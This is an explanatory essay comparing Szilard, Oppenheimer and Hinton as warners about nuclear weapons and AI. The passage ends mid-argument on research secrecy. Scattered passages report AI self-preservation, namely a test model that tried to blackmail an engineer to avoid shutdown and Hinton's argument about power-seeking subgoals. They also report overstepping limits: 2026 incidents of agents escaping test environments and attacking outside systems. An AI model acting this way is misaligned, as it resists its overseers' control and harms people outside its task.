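# Scientists Who Warned About Their Own Technology: Szilard, Oppenheimer and Hinton

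## The three scientists and what they warned about

Leo Szilard, J. Robert Oppenheimer and Geoffrey Hinton each helped create a powerful technology and then warned about it. Szilard (1898–1964) was a Hungarian-born physicist who conceived the nuclear chain reaction, the process that makes an atomic bomb explode. Oppenheimer (1904–1967), an American physicist, directed the laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, that designed the first atomic bombs. Hinton, a British-Canadian computer scientist born in 1947, helped work out how artificial neural networks can learn, and nearly all current AI is based on that work.

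Comparisons between the bomb and AI are common. *How Scientists and Engineers Can Help Shape Technologies* (Glaser, 2025), a lecture to American physicists in a series named after Szilard, covers both the warnings of 1939 and the politics of AI regulation. Glaser also pointed to a difference between the two periods. Governments funded and controlled the major inventions of the twentieth century, and the hardware was bulky and fairly easy to recognise, whereas private companies fund AI, and a military system can look just like a civilian one. Hinton therefore has to persuade several governments as well as the companies, while Szilard in 1939 had to persuade only one government.

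### Szilard and the chain reaction

Szilard studied physics in Berlin, where he got to know Albert Einstein, and left for London in 1933 after Hitler came to power. On 12 September that year he read in *The Times* that Ernest Rutherford, the most eminent nuclear physicist of the day, had dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine". Hargittai writes in *Leo Szilard* that Szilard was waiting at a traffic light near Russell Square when he realized that if a nucleus struck by one neutron gave out two, those two could strike two more nuclei and release four, and so on without limit. Hargittai also says that Szilard pictured the nucleus splitting, but this cannot be right for 1933, because nobody knew that a nucleus could split until Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found the evidence in Berlin in December 1938. Szilard thought beryllium or iodine might sustain such a reaction, but he lacked the money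 to search through the elements. He filed a patent on the idea in 1934.

Fission was the missing reaction. When a neutron enters a nucleus of uranium-235, a rare form of the metal, the nucleus becomes unstable and breaks into two smaller nuclei, which fly apart at great speed. The split also releases two or three neutrons. One fission releases about 200 million electronvolts of energy, whereas burning one atom of carbon releases about four electronvolts.

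Whether a chain reaction follows depends on *k*, the average number of neutrons from each fission that go on to cause another. If *k* is below one, the reaction dies out. If it is exactly one, the reaction holds steady, as in a power reactor. Above one, the reaction grows exponentially, and after *n* generations each original fission has led to *k*ⁿ new ones. With *k* = 2, about eighty generations would split every nucleus in a kilogram of uranium-235 in less than a millionth of a second. A small lump of uranium does not explode, because too many neutrons escape through its surface. The smallest amount that can keep the reaction going is called the critical mass.

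Szilard moved to the United States in 1938, and early in 1939 he and Walter Zinn were among the physicists who showed that fission in uranium releases spare neutrons. He later joined the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, part of the Manhattan Project, the secret US programme that built the bomb. He watched the first self-sustaining chain reaction there on 2 December 1942. Afterwards he shook hands with Enrico Fermi, who had led the work, and called it a "black day in the history of mankind", a remark that Glaser quotes.

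Szilard's views on using the bomb changed during the war. Hargittai recounts that in January 1944 Szilard wrote to Vannevar Bush, the head of US wartime research, that political control of the world's uranium would hardly be possible unless the public had seen atomic bombs used in the war. Eighteen months later he was collecting signatures against dropping one on Japan.

### Oppenheimer and the bomb

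General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, asked Oppenheimer on 15 October 1942 to head a new weapon design laboratory, according to the career chronology of the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. Oppenheimer took charge of Los Alamos in 1943 and had a bomb 27 months later, by the Los Alamos National Laboratory's count. The first test, code-named Trinity, took place on 16 July 1945.

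Oppenheimer did not dissent during the war, and he stood in the way of some who did. He belonged to the four-man Scientific Panel of the Interim Committee, the group that advised President Truman on the bomb. Macmillan's *Petition to the President of the United States, July 17, 1945* (1945), a textbook edition of Szilard's petition, notes that the panel recommended using the weapon against Japan. In a recollection reproduced by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Edward Teller, another physicist at Los Alamos, said long afterwards that he had meant to circulate the petition there until Oppenheimer told him that scientists "have no business to meddle in political pressure of that kind". Teller's letter from the time, *Edward Teller's Reply to Szilard's Request* (1945), is less flattering to him. It presented the refusal as his own decision, reached after some thought, and added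 that no amount of protest "will save our souls". Bad feeling between the two men may have influenced Teller's later account, though that account does fit the advice Oppenheimer was giving in Washington.

Oppenheimer gave his own warning on 17 August 1945, eight days after the bombing of Nagasaki, in *Letter to Secretary of War Henry Stimson*, which he wrote on behalf of the whole panel. He argued that better weapons would not keep the United States safe and that safety "can be based only on making future wars impossible". He asked the government to make whatever international arrangements that required.

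He then had several years of influence. OSTI's *Robert Oppenheimer*, a profile from the US Department of Energy's information office, credits him with a prominent part in the Acheson-Lilienthal report of 1946, an American plan for international control of atomic energy. From 1947 he chaired the General Advisory Committee, the scientists who advised the new Atomic Energy Commission. There he opposed the hydrogen bomb, a weapon that uses a fission explosion to set off nuclear fusion. In June 1954 the commission revoked his security clearance, alleging communist ties. The US Secretary of Energy vacated that decision in 2022, 55 years after his death.

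### Hinton and neural networks

Hinton's contribution was to a method. An artificial neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, called weights, adds up the results and passes a figure on to the next layer. The weights start out random, so the output is nonsense. In training, engineers feed the network an example and measure the error, *L*, between its output and the answer they wanted. A calculation called backpropagation then runs backwards through the layers and finds how much the error would change if each weight changed slightly. Every weight *w* moves a small step in the direction that makes the error smaller:

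*w*(new) = *w* − η · ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here η sets the size of the step. After very many such steps, the network can translate, write code or prove theorems. Hinton, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams made backpropagation widely known in a 1986 paper. Engineers choose the examples and the measure of error, but nobody writes out the finished network's behaviour line by line, and nobody can simply read its aims off the weights. These limits are relevant to the argument about danger.

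Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. He left Google in May 2023 so he could talk freely about the risks of AI, and won the Nobel Prize in physics in 2024. He has since taken his warnings to higher and higher levels of government. He spoke to US senators at a Capitol briefing on 16 September 2026. Euronews' *EU leaders debate benefits and dangers of AI at Dublin summit* (2026) reported that he joined the EU's heads of government in November for a discussion of AI.

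They have also become more specific. In an interview of 6 October 2026, which Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026) summarised for Chinese readers, Hinton called for something like the approval process for new drugs. A company would have to show independent assessors that a frontier model (one of the most capable in existence) was safe before releasing it. He thought governments might have only a year or two to set this up. He did not expect AI development to stop.

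### Four kinds of warning

These men gave warnings of four kinds, and the kinds ask governments for different things, sometimes for opposite things.

Szilard's best-known warning was about Germany. In the *Einstein-Szilard Letter* (1939), which Einstein signed, the two men told President Roosevelt that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs and that Germany had stopped selling ore from the Czechoslovak mines. They proposed that someone Roosevelt trusted, perhaps without an official post, should press government departments to secure uranium for the United States and should also "speed up the experimental work". A warning that someone else may build a technology first is an argument for building it, and that argument is still used today. Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, writes that the AI company Anthropic's reason for carrying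 on is that China might get there first. Hinton told Kennedy he was not convinced, and Kennedy places him firmly among those who want to slow down.

Some warnings oppose a particular use of a technology without requiring anyone to stop making it. In 1944, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr argued against using the bomb before telling Stalin about it. *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), which Szilard and 69 co-signers addressed to Truman on 17 July 1945, opposed dropping the bomb on Japan unless the United States had first published its surrender terms in detail.

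Others warn against the next, stronger version. In 1949 Oppenheimer's committee advised against the hydrogen bomb, which the Institute for Advanced Study, where he was then director, describes as a thousand times more powerful than the atomic bomb. Infoplease's *Oppenheimer, J. Robert* lists his grounds as technical, financial and moral. Szilard took the opposite position. After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, he feared a race for hydrogen bombs, and by Hargittai's account he went to the White House because he worried that the United States was doing too little to keep up. This account rests on a speech Szilard gave in 1954 and a conversation Hargittai had fifty years later, so the details may have changed in the retelling. Both men thought the weapon was terrible, but they disagreed because Szilard was focused on the Soviet Union and Oppenheimer on the weapon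 itself.

Hinton's main warning is that AI may escape its makers' control, even if nobody intends harm. A capable system with a goal will work out intermediate steps towards it, and some steps, such as staying switched on or getting more computing power, help with almost any goal. People who might interfere then become obstacles. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people". The nuclear cases offer little precedent for this because a bomb has no aims. The physicists who spoke of losing control of it mostly meant that governments would fail to restrain one another.

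One document can contain more than one kind of warning. In September 2026 a group of more than twenty researchers, among them Hinton, Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist, published a paper on AI systems that automate AI research. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) summarises it. The researchers feared that such systems could squeeze years of progress into months or less, which is a warning about the next version. They also feared that people could lose control of the result, at the extreme to the point of extinction. They could cite a recent incident in which about 1,200 of OpenAI's internal agents had reached the internet without authorisation.

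### Four questions to ask of a warning

Katja Grace, a researcher on AI risk, examined Szilard's record in a 72-page study to see whether he had foreseen a danger and reduced it. *New report*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists her findings, which suggest four questions that apply equally well to Oppenheimer and Hinton.

Most warnings make several claims, and some can be true while others are wrong. Szilard was right that a chain reaction was possible and that it could produce a bomb thousands of times more powerful than any before. He also warned of a German threat, but Germany's programme ended up far behind the American one, for reasons that mostly had nothing to do with him.

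Meeting politicians is only part of being heard. Huxiu reports that Hinton left the senators' briefing slightly more hopeful, but he pointed out that the senators who chose to come were the ones already worried. Governments can also listen and then change their minds. The 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in Britain set up an international panel of 96 experts. Gilbert + Tobin's *Final report of the IPCC of AI* says the panel's first full report, 300 pages long, arrived just before the Paris summit of February 2025. At that summit, US Vice President J. D. Vance said that the AI future would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety".

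Judging whether a warning changed policy requires estimating what would have happened without it. Hargittai writes that the 1939 letter eventually led to the Manhattan Project. Grace found that it prompted Roosevelt to create an advisory committee on uranium, but that this committee does not seem to have caused the later acceleration of the American programme. Grace's account is less flattering to Szilard and more careful about cause, and it shows how easy it is to assume that a letter changed events because a president read it.

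Warnings about a technology can have side effects. The 1939 letter may have contributed to the making of the atomic bomb, which was used on Japan, a country the letter never mentions. With AI, a warning about a product's power can also advertise it. Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion* advises some skepticism when company insiders predict superintelligence, AI that exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, because the companies gain from hype. Kennedy observed in November 2026 that investors had rushed to buy into Anthropic's share offering despite its chief executive's talk of AI wiping out humanity.

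### Timeline

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 September 1933 | Szilard conceives the neutron chain reaction in London |
| December 1938 | Hahn and Strassmann find evidence of fission in Berlin |
| 2 August 1939 | Einstein signs the letter to Roosevelt |
| 2 December 1942 | Fermi's team in Chicago achieves the first self-sustaining chain reaction |
| 1943 | Oppenheimer becomes director of Los Alamos |
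| 16 July 1945 | Trinity, the first test of an atomic bomb |
| 17 July 1945 | Szilard and 69 colleagues date their petition to Truman |
| 6 and 9 August 1945 | The United States bombs Hiroshima and Nagasaki |
| 17 August 1945 | Oppenheimer writes to Stimson |
| 1946 | Acheson-Lilienthal report on international control |
| 29 August 1949 | The Soviet Union tests its first atomic bomb |
| October 1949 | The General Advisory Committee advises against the hydrogen bomb |
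| January 1950 | Truman orders work on the hydrogen bomb to go ahead |
| August 1953 | The Soviet Union tests what it calls a hydrogen bomb |
| 29 June 1954 | The Atomic Energy Commission revokes Oppenheimer's clearance |
| May 2023 | Hinton leaves Google |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Park summit on AI safety |
| 20 May 2024 | Hinton and co-authors publish a paper on extreme AI risks in *Science* |
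| October 2024 | Hinton wins a share of the Nobel Prize in physics |
| February 2025 | Paris AI summit |
| 16 September 2026 | Hinton briefs US senators |
| 28 September 2026 | Hinton, Bengio and others publish their paper on automated AI research |
| 9–11 November 2026 | Hinton hosts three evenings of public lectures on AI safety in Toronto |
| 13 November 2026 | Hinton addresses EU leaders in Dublin |
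| 20 November 2026 | Channel 4 News publishes Hinton's view that there is a "significant chance" of AI exterminating humanity |

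## Estimating how serious the danger is

By Szilard's account, he and Fermi each thought his own position on a chain reaction was the conservative one in early 1939. Fermi wanted to play down the possibility, while Szilard wanted to assume that a chain reaction would happen and take precautions. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, describes similar confusion at an AI conference in 2015. AI developers thought it conservative to assume that progress would not outrun expectations, while people who worked on safety thought it conservative to assume that it would.

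Szilard's kind of caution is a good reason to investigate a danger, but it doesn't show how large the danger is. To estimate that, someone has to describe how the harm would happen, identify the quantities it depends on, and measure or at least set limits on them. Other people must then be able to check the work. Physicists on the Manhattan Project did much of this in 1942, when they feared that their bomb might ignite the atmosphere.

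### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942 Oppenheimer led a small group of theorists at Berkeley who were considering a hydrogen bomb. They hoped to use a fission bomb to heat deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, until its nuclei fused. Teller asked what the same heat would do to the air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and nitrogen nuclei can release energy when they fuse, so the first reactions might heat the surrounding air enough to set off more, spreading around the world. The hydrogen in seawater raised a similar worry. Ord notes that a single secret test, German or American, could have caused the disaster.

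Oppenheimer took a train to see Arthur Compton, the head of the Metallurgical Laboratory, at Compton's lakeside holiday home in Michigan. Compton later recalled thinking it "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. According to Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, the two men concluded that they needed further experiments to be sure.

Hans Bethe, who later led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, had meanwhile worked on the problem himself. In an interview printed in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe said he had found the reaction "just incredibly unlikely" and had soon convinced Teller and Oppenheimer. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* quotes him saying "I didn't believe it from the first minute" and adds that he would not have bothered to go to Michigan. Bethe's instinct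 was right, but Compton had no way to check it, so Oppenheimer was right to make the trip.

### The energy balance

A fire spreads only if it heats its surroundings faster than they cool. In 1946, the year after the Trinity test, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller applied that idea to air in a secret Los Alamos report numbered LA-602. In simplified form, fusion heats each cubic centimetre of air at the rate

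*P*(fusion) = ½ *n*² ⟨σ*v*⟩ *Q*

Here *n* is the number of nitrogen nuclei in that volume, *v* is the speed at which two of them approach each other, and *Q* is the energy from one fusion. The cross section, σ, is the effective target area that one nucleus presents to another, so a larger σ means more frequent fusion. The angle brackets mean an average over the speeds found at a given temperature.

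Cooling comes mainly from electrons. As hot electrons swerve past nuclei they give off X-rays, and air is so transparent to these that the energy escapes. The three physicists divided the rate of loss by the rate of heating and called the result the safety factor:

*S* = *P*(radiation) / *P*(fusion)

If *S* stays above one, the burning dies out.

Nobody had measured σ for nitrogen, so the physicists chose a value that exaggerated the danger. They used the full geometric size of the nucleus, about two barns (a barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres), as if every collision led to fusion. Nuclei are positively charged and repel each other, so at moderate energies nearly all of them bounce apart. The physicists also assumed that each fusion released 17.7 million electronvolts, the most that the likely reactions could yield. Wiescher and Langanke write that even with these assumptions, energy losses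 exceeded gains at every temperature.

The margin *S* falls as the temperature rises, reaching the low single digits at around ten million electronvolts, or more than a hundred billion degrees. A modest error in σ could have wiped out a margin that small. The stronger protection was that no bomb could heat enough air to such a temperature. The heated ball of air would need a radius of about 57 metres, because fast particles would escape from a smaller one before passing on their energy. Heating that much air would take the complete fission of well over a thousand tonnes of uranium or plutonium, whereas about one kilogram fissioned at Trinity.

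LA-602 nevertheless concluded that the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory basis in experiment, which "makes further work on the subject highly desirable". That work was not done until the early 1950s, when Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. Alexander Zucker, one of the young physicists on the team, recalled that for security reasons nobody told them directly why the measurements mattered. The team found that fusion was less likely than LA-602 had assumed. According to Wiescher and Langanke, bombs heat the air to only a few million degrees, which is far too cool for nitrogen to fuse.

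### Checking the answer in secret

Compton had reacted most strongly to the danger, but Bethe told Horgan that Compton never saw Bethe's calculations or Konopinski's better ones. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck interviewed Compton and reported that he had approved the test after calculating that the odds of ignition were slightly less than one in three million. Bethe wrote that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there was "no chance whatever" of ignition.

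Bethe was right about nitrogen, but a reader of his proof would still have had to ask how likely it was to contain a mistake. The full chance of disaster has two parts:

*P*(disaster) = *P*(sound) × *P*(disaster if sound) + *P*(flawed) × *P*(disaster if flawed)

Suppose a calculation puts the risk of disaster at one in three million, but one such calculation in a thousand contains a serious flaw, and a flawed one hides a real disaster one time in a hundred. The chance that a flaw is hiding a disaster is then one in 100,000, about thirty times the calculated risk. These figures are invented, but they show why outside checking matters most when the calculated risk is tiny.

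Wartime secrecy prevented that checking. Ord observes that an ordinary academic paper gets more external review than this calculation did, and that the physicists had a motive to find the bomb safe because their country wanted it. He suggests two remedies that would have worked even in secret. The project could have told a "red team" to make the best case against going ahead, and given the same problem to a second, independent group.

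Outsiders raised the question once they knew the bomb existed. In March 1946, before a planned underwater test, the Nobel-winning physicist Percy Bridgman wrote to Bethe to ask whether it might ignite the sea. Bridgman admitted that he knew little nuclear physics. He feared a public backlash against science if the argument for safety later proved flimsy. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood of the Livermore weapons laboratory published a fuller analysis in an open journal. They found that the oceans could burn only if seawater contained twenty times as much deuterium as it does and someone set off a bomb of about twenty million megatons.

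### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, in a test named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. It yielded 15 megatons, more than twice what its designers had expected. Ord puts their estimate at about 5 megatons, Brookings' *Castle Bravo* at 5 to 6, and Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* at 6 to 7.

The mistake concerned the fuel, a compound of lithium and deuterium. When a neutron hits lithium-6, the reaction makes tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily with deuterium. The designers assumed that lithium-7, the other natural form, would contribute nothing, so they left it out of the calculation even though it made up 60 percent of the lithium. But fast neutrons broke up the lithium-7 too and produced more tritium. By Ord's account, the lithium-7 supplied more of the energy than the lithium-6 did.

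Ord sees this as a reason to doubt the ignition calculation too, because the weapon designers of 1954 had more time and knew more about fusion, yet still made a major error. The comparison is a little harsh, since the designers were trying to predict the most likely yield, whereas LA-602 deliberately overestimated the danger. But their mistake was to overlook a reaction, and pessimistic numbers for the known reactions don't protect against that. LA-602 itself acknowledged a "distant" chance that the atmosphere might burn in some less simple way.

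The usual story of Castle Bravo also omits the precautions described in *Castle Bravo* (2013), a US defence report. The task force's scientists had asked Los Alamos for an upper limit on the yield as well as a best guess, and on 18 February 1954 they received a limit of about 15 megatons. They used that limit to plan how to protect people and the best guess to plan how to protect equipment. William Ogle, who commanded the scientific group, had already ordered safety distances for aircraft based on his own, still higher estimate. The report suggests that this may have prevented immediate deaths.

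Fallout from the test spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The defence report argues that the islands would have been contaminated even at the expected yield, because a later 7-megaton test in the same series produced a cloud of about the same size. Predicting the yield correctly would not have spared the islanders, whose safety depended on a separate forecast of where the debris would fall.

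### Why Hinton changed his mind

Hinton's alarm in 2023 also started from a mechanism. He had come to think that digital intelligence might be a better kind than the biological one, because identical copies of a model can pool what they learn. He explained the idea in a public interview in July 2025, which Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025) transcribes. Engineers make many copies of one network and train each on different data. Each copy runs backpropagation on its own share, and the engineers average the results and apply the same correction to every copy:

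*w*(new) = *w* − η · (*g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *g*ₙ) / *n*

Here *g*₁ is the first copy's slope of the error with respect to the weight *w*, *g*₂ is the second copy's, and so on for *n* copies. Every copy then benefits from data that only one of them saw.

People cannot share what they know by copying connection strengths from one brain to another, because each brain is wired differently. They have to put it into sentences, and Hinton estimates that a sentence carries about 100 bits. Copies of a model with a trillion weights can share trillions of bits at each exchange, at least ten billion times as much.

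This is a strong argument that AI could come to know far more than any person, but it does not show that AI would harm people. Hinton's case for harm relies on his argument that a capable system would seek power and resist being switched off. His evidence in 2025 was that a language model had tried to blackmail an engineer who was about to switch it off. Researchers had devised the scenario as a test, so the result shows that such behaviour can arise but is weak evidence of how often it would in ordinary use.

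Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, disagreed on both points. According to the interviewer, LeCun thought that current systems lacked a model of the world and could not plan, and that they would have bad intentions only if people designed them in. Hinton replied that the systems were improving in all those areas, and later progress has confirmed this for reasoning and planning. Their disagreement about intentions is harder to settle because it concerns systems more capable than any researchers have studied so far.

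### The 10 to 20 percent figure

Hinton puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity in the coming decades at 10 to 20 percent. In the 2025 interview he accepted a figure of 20 percent within twenty years. When asked, he confirmed that he meant a 20 percent chance of losing everyone, not the certain loss of 20 percent of people. He said that such numbers "are all just gut feelings" and that there was no really good way to estimate them.

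Hinton's figure of 10 to 20 percent summarizes his beliefs after half a century in the field. He did not derive it from past cases, since there are none, or from a model with measured inputs, so the range is not a margin of error like the one in an opinion poll. The figure still shows that he considers the chance of extinction low but not negligible, which the word "risk" alone would not convey.

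Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, attacked the figure in September 2026 on Ezra Klein's *New York Times* podcast. Constantin (2026), in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, reports that Huang called it "not grounded on science" and said of Hinton, "All of his predictions have been wrong." Hinton answered in October that he was pointing to a serious risk, not making a specific prediction. He said nobody would board a bus after hearing it had a 10 percent chance of crashing.

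Huang is right that no scientific procedure produced the number, as Hinton himself had said. But no scientific procedure produces a lower number either, and Nvidia's sales depend on AI companies continuing to build. Hinton's bus analogy is a reason to think a 10 percent risk would be too high, but it is not evidence that the risk is 10 percent. Bus companies can estimate their risk from crash records, and AI has no comparable records. The two men disagree less about what to do than their quarrel suggests, since Huang said in the same interview that laboratories should not ship AI they do not control.

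Hinton got one well-known forecast wrong. In 2016 he expected AI to interpret most medical images within about five years, with radiologists only checking the results. He told an interviewer in 2025 that he had been wrong "by about a factor of three", though he did not mean exactly three, and that this was partly because he had underestimated how conservative the medical profession was. The mistake is a reason to distrust his dates, especially where people have to adopt a technology before it has any effect. It has less bearing on a system that gets out of its developers' control, because its effects would not depend on institutions choosing to adopt it.

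### What other experts think

A survey can show whether other researchers share one person's judgement. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. They asked some of them how likely it was that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median answer was 5 percent. They asked others a narrower question, how likely it was that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome, and the median was 10 percent.

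Those medians are inconsistent. Loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so it cannot be more likely than all of them together. Respondents probably gave higher estimates for the second wording because it brought a vivid story to mind. Many researchers evidently take the danger seriously, but the survey is too imprecise to distinguish a 5 percent risk from a 10 percent one, and it predates today's systems by several generations.

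In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tried to find out why informed people disagree so much about the danger. In April and May 2023 they brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting contests. Participants read, argued and made forecasts for eight weeks, and the median sceptic put in 80 hours. In the study, an "existential catastrophe" meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

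| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI causes extinction, a halving of the population or very low well-being within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

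The groups disagreed mostly about how quickly change would come. They almost agreed on how powerful future AI would be, and they could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the many species that died out after humans arrived.

Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would bring the groups closer together. One of the best was whether independent testers would find an AI able to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Even learning that answer would narrow the gap by only about 5 percent on average, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5 for a typical pair. The study was small, and staff at its funder had helped to choose the concerned participants,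 so its medians do not represent experts in general. But two months of careful argument barely changed the participants' views, even though they were trying to understand one another.

### What the 2026 incidents add

The sceptics in that study gave little weight to long theoretical arguments but said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would change their minds. Such demonstrations began to appear in 2026. Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) describes a series of incidents in which models escaped poorly secured test environments and, in some cases, broke into outside systems. In one, AI agents that had escaped OpenAI's limits attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hinton remarked in October that people had recently dismissed as science fiction the idea of rogue agents that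 talk to each other.

LeCun did not sign the open letter that Hinton and about 400 others issued that month. He has argued that the incidents mainly reflect engineering failures rather than an existential risk. He has a point, because a better-sealed test environment might have stopped them. People could also still switch the systems off, and OpenAI was able to pause its training afterwards. But Hinton's argument depends on capable systems acting outside the limits that people set, as these systems did, even if the failures can be explained.

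How far such evidence should move anyone depends on how much more likely it is in a dangerous world than in a safe one. Bayes' rule states this exactly:

odds after = odds before × *P*(incident if AI is dangerous) / *P*(incident if AI is safe)

If careless engineering would make the break-ins equally likely in either world, as LeCun's view implies, the ratio is one and nobody should change their estimate. If the ratio is three, someone who began at 20 percent should move to 43 percent, and a sceptic who began at 0.12 percent should move to 0.36 percent. The gap between them in percentage points grows even though both have taken the evidence into account.

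### Calculated and judged risks

Physicists could calculate the risk of igniting the atmosphere because it depended on nitrogen, whose behaviour is not affected by human decisions. They could also set an upper limit on the quantities they did not know, which a later team could measure. The risk Hinton warns about cannot be calculated this way because it depends on how engineers will train systems that do not yet exist and on how companies and governments will respond. The nuclear scientists also had to make judgements of this kind, as when the Franck Report of 1945 forecast an arms race.

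Parts of a risk estimated by judgment can still be tested. Evaluators can find out whether a model can copy itself or resist being shut down, even if they cannot measure how wisely governments would react to the result. A forecaster can also say exactly what would happen, by what date, and which findings would change the estimate. For his own figure, Hinton specified the outcome and the date more clearly than the findings that would change it.

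These estimates don't establish how much risk is acceptable. If Buck reported Compton's account correctly, Compton went ahead with the bomb despite a risk of about one in three million. The sceptical forecasters' figure for AI, 0.12 percent, is about 3,600 times higher. One of them wrote that a 1 percent risk and a 25 percent risk should lead to the same policy, because both were "too damn high".

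## Withholding research results

A scientist who thinks a discovery is dangerous can choose not to publish it without anyone's permission. From 1934 to 1940, Szilard tried to keep his own results secret and to persuade others to do the same. His best-known failed attempt came close to working. The withholding of results on graphite and plutonium, his two best-known successes, now looks less important than it did to historians in the 1970s.

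### The secret patent

Physicists in the 1930s often took out patents to keep some control over their work and to put any profits back into research. British law also let inventors assign weapons patents to the Crown and have them kept secret, but few scientists did this. In 1934 Szilard applied for a patent on the chain reaction, and in 1936 he assigned it to the Admiralty. He persuaded the government to keep it secret by warning of a small but real chance that it would lead to a bomb, as Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret*.

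The patent kept Szilard's idea from everyone outside a few British offices, but the secrecy had no visible effect. Szilard did not yet know of a reaction that would work, so a German reader would have learned little from the patent. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, the historian told Grace that Szilard never expected a patent to stop the Germans. He hoped that British officials would examine the idea and pay for experiments, but they were not interested. On 21 December 1938 Szilard gave up and asked the Admiralty to withdraw the patent. Five weeks later, after hearing about fission, he cabled to reinstate it.

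In 1935 Szilard suggested to Frederick Lindemann, the head of physics at Oxford, that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. He predicted that many people would think any action premature "until it will be too late to take any action".

### The publication ban of 1939

After the discovery of fission, the urgent question was whether a splitting nucleus releases neutrons. Szilard wanted to keep Germany from learning of a positive answer. He thought the people most likely to find one were Fermi, who had just arrived at Columbia University in New York, and Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris.

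Fermi's first response to the idea of withholding results was "Nuts!" In his reminiscences, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalls going with the physicist Isidor Rabi to ask why. Fermi said a chain reaction was only a remote possibility, perhaps 10 percent. Rabi replied that 10 percent was not remote "if it means that we may die of it".

The approach to the French about withholding results was half-hearted. Szilard first wrote to Joliot on 2 February 1939, warning of bombs that would be "extremely dangerous in general and particularly in the hands of certain governments". But he called the letter a precaution and promised to cable if the Americans decided anything. Two days later Fermi wrote to Paris about his own fission work without mentioning secrecy. Weeks passed without a cable, and the French assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea. On 18 March they reported in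 *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

Szilard and Zinn had seen the same neutrons on 3 March, using a gram of radium Szilard had rented with a borrowed $2,000. They and Fermi's team had sent papers to the *Physical Review* and then asked the journal to hold them. Fermi thought scientists had a moral duty to publish, but he had agreed to follow the majority. Once the French note appeared, he thought there was no secret left to protect. Szilard pointed out that nobody had yet published the crucial number of neutrons per fission. He also expected Joliot-Curie to stop publishing if the Americans stayed silent, because they would be reading his results while he could not read theirs.

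On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a full proposal to Paris. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, so that the date of receipt would protect their claim to a discovery. The journals would delay printing, and laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists and Bohr agreed, although Bohr doubted it would work.

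Joliot-Curie answered that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late, because American newspapers had already heard about neutron research in Washington. Szilard pointed out that this research concerned a different, harmless effect, but Joliot-Curie decided to publish anyway. On 22 April his team reported in *Nature* that each fission released three to four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5).

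Columbia stopped withholding its own results partly because of a misunderstanding. Rabi concluded that the secret was out when he discovered that Maurice Goldhaber, a physicist in Illinois, knew the results. In fact, Szilard himself had told Goldhaber in confidence.

The April paper alarmed scientists in several countries. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn his government. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the war office. Ord dates a secret German meeting on fission to 29 April, a week after the paper, and a secret war office project followed immediately.

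MIRI's conclusion that the French publication caused several powers to start nuclear weapons programmes may be too strong. According to *Nuclear Fission* (1986), a study of reactions to the discovery, it was common knowledge in 1939 that fission had brought a bomb closer. Harteck also said after the war that German research had been short of money, which gave him a reason to write regardless of what the French did. The French paper probably explains why the German project began in April better than why it began at all.

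### Why one refusal was enough

In a letter of 19 April, Joliot-Curie told Szilard that he accepted the principle of an agreement, but that it could work only if it covered every laboratory capable of taking up the question. Simple arithmetic supports him. If *n* laboratories can make a discovery, and each independently keeps quiet with probability *p*, then

*P*(secret holds) = *p*ⁿ

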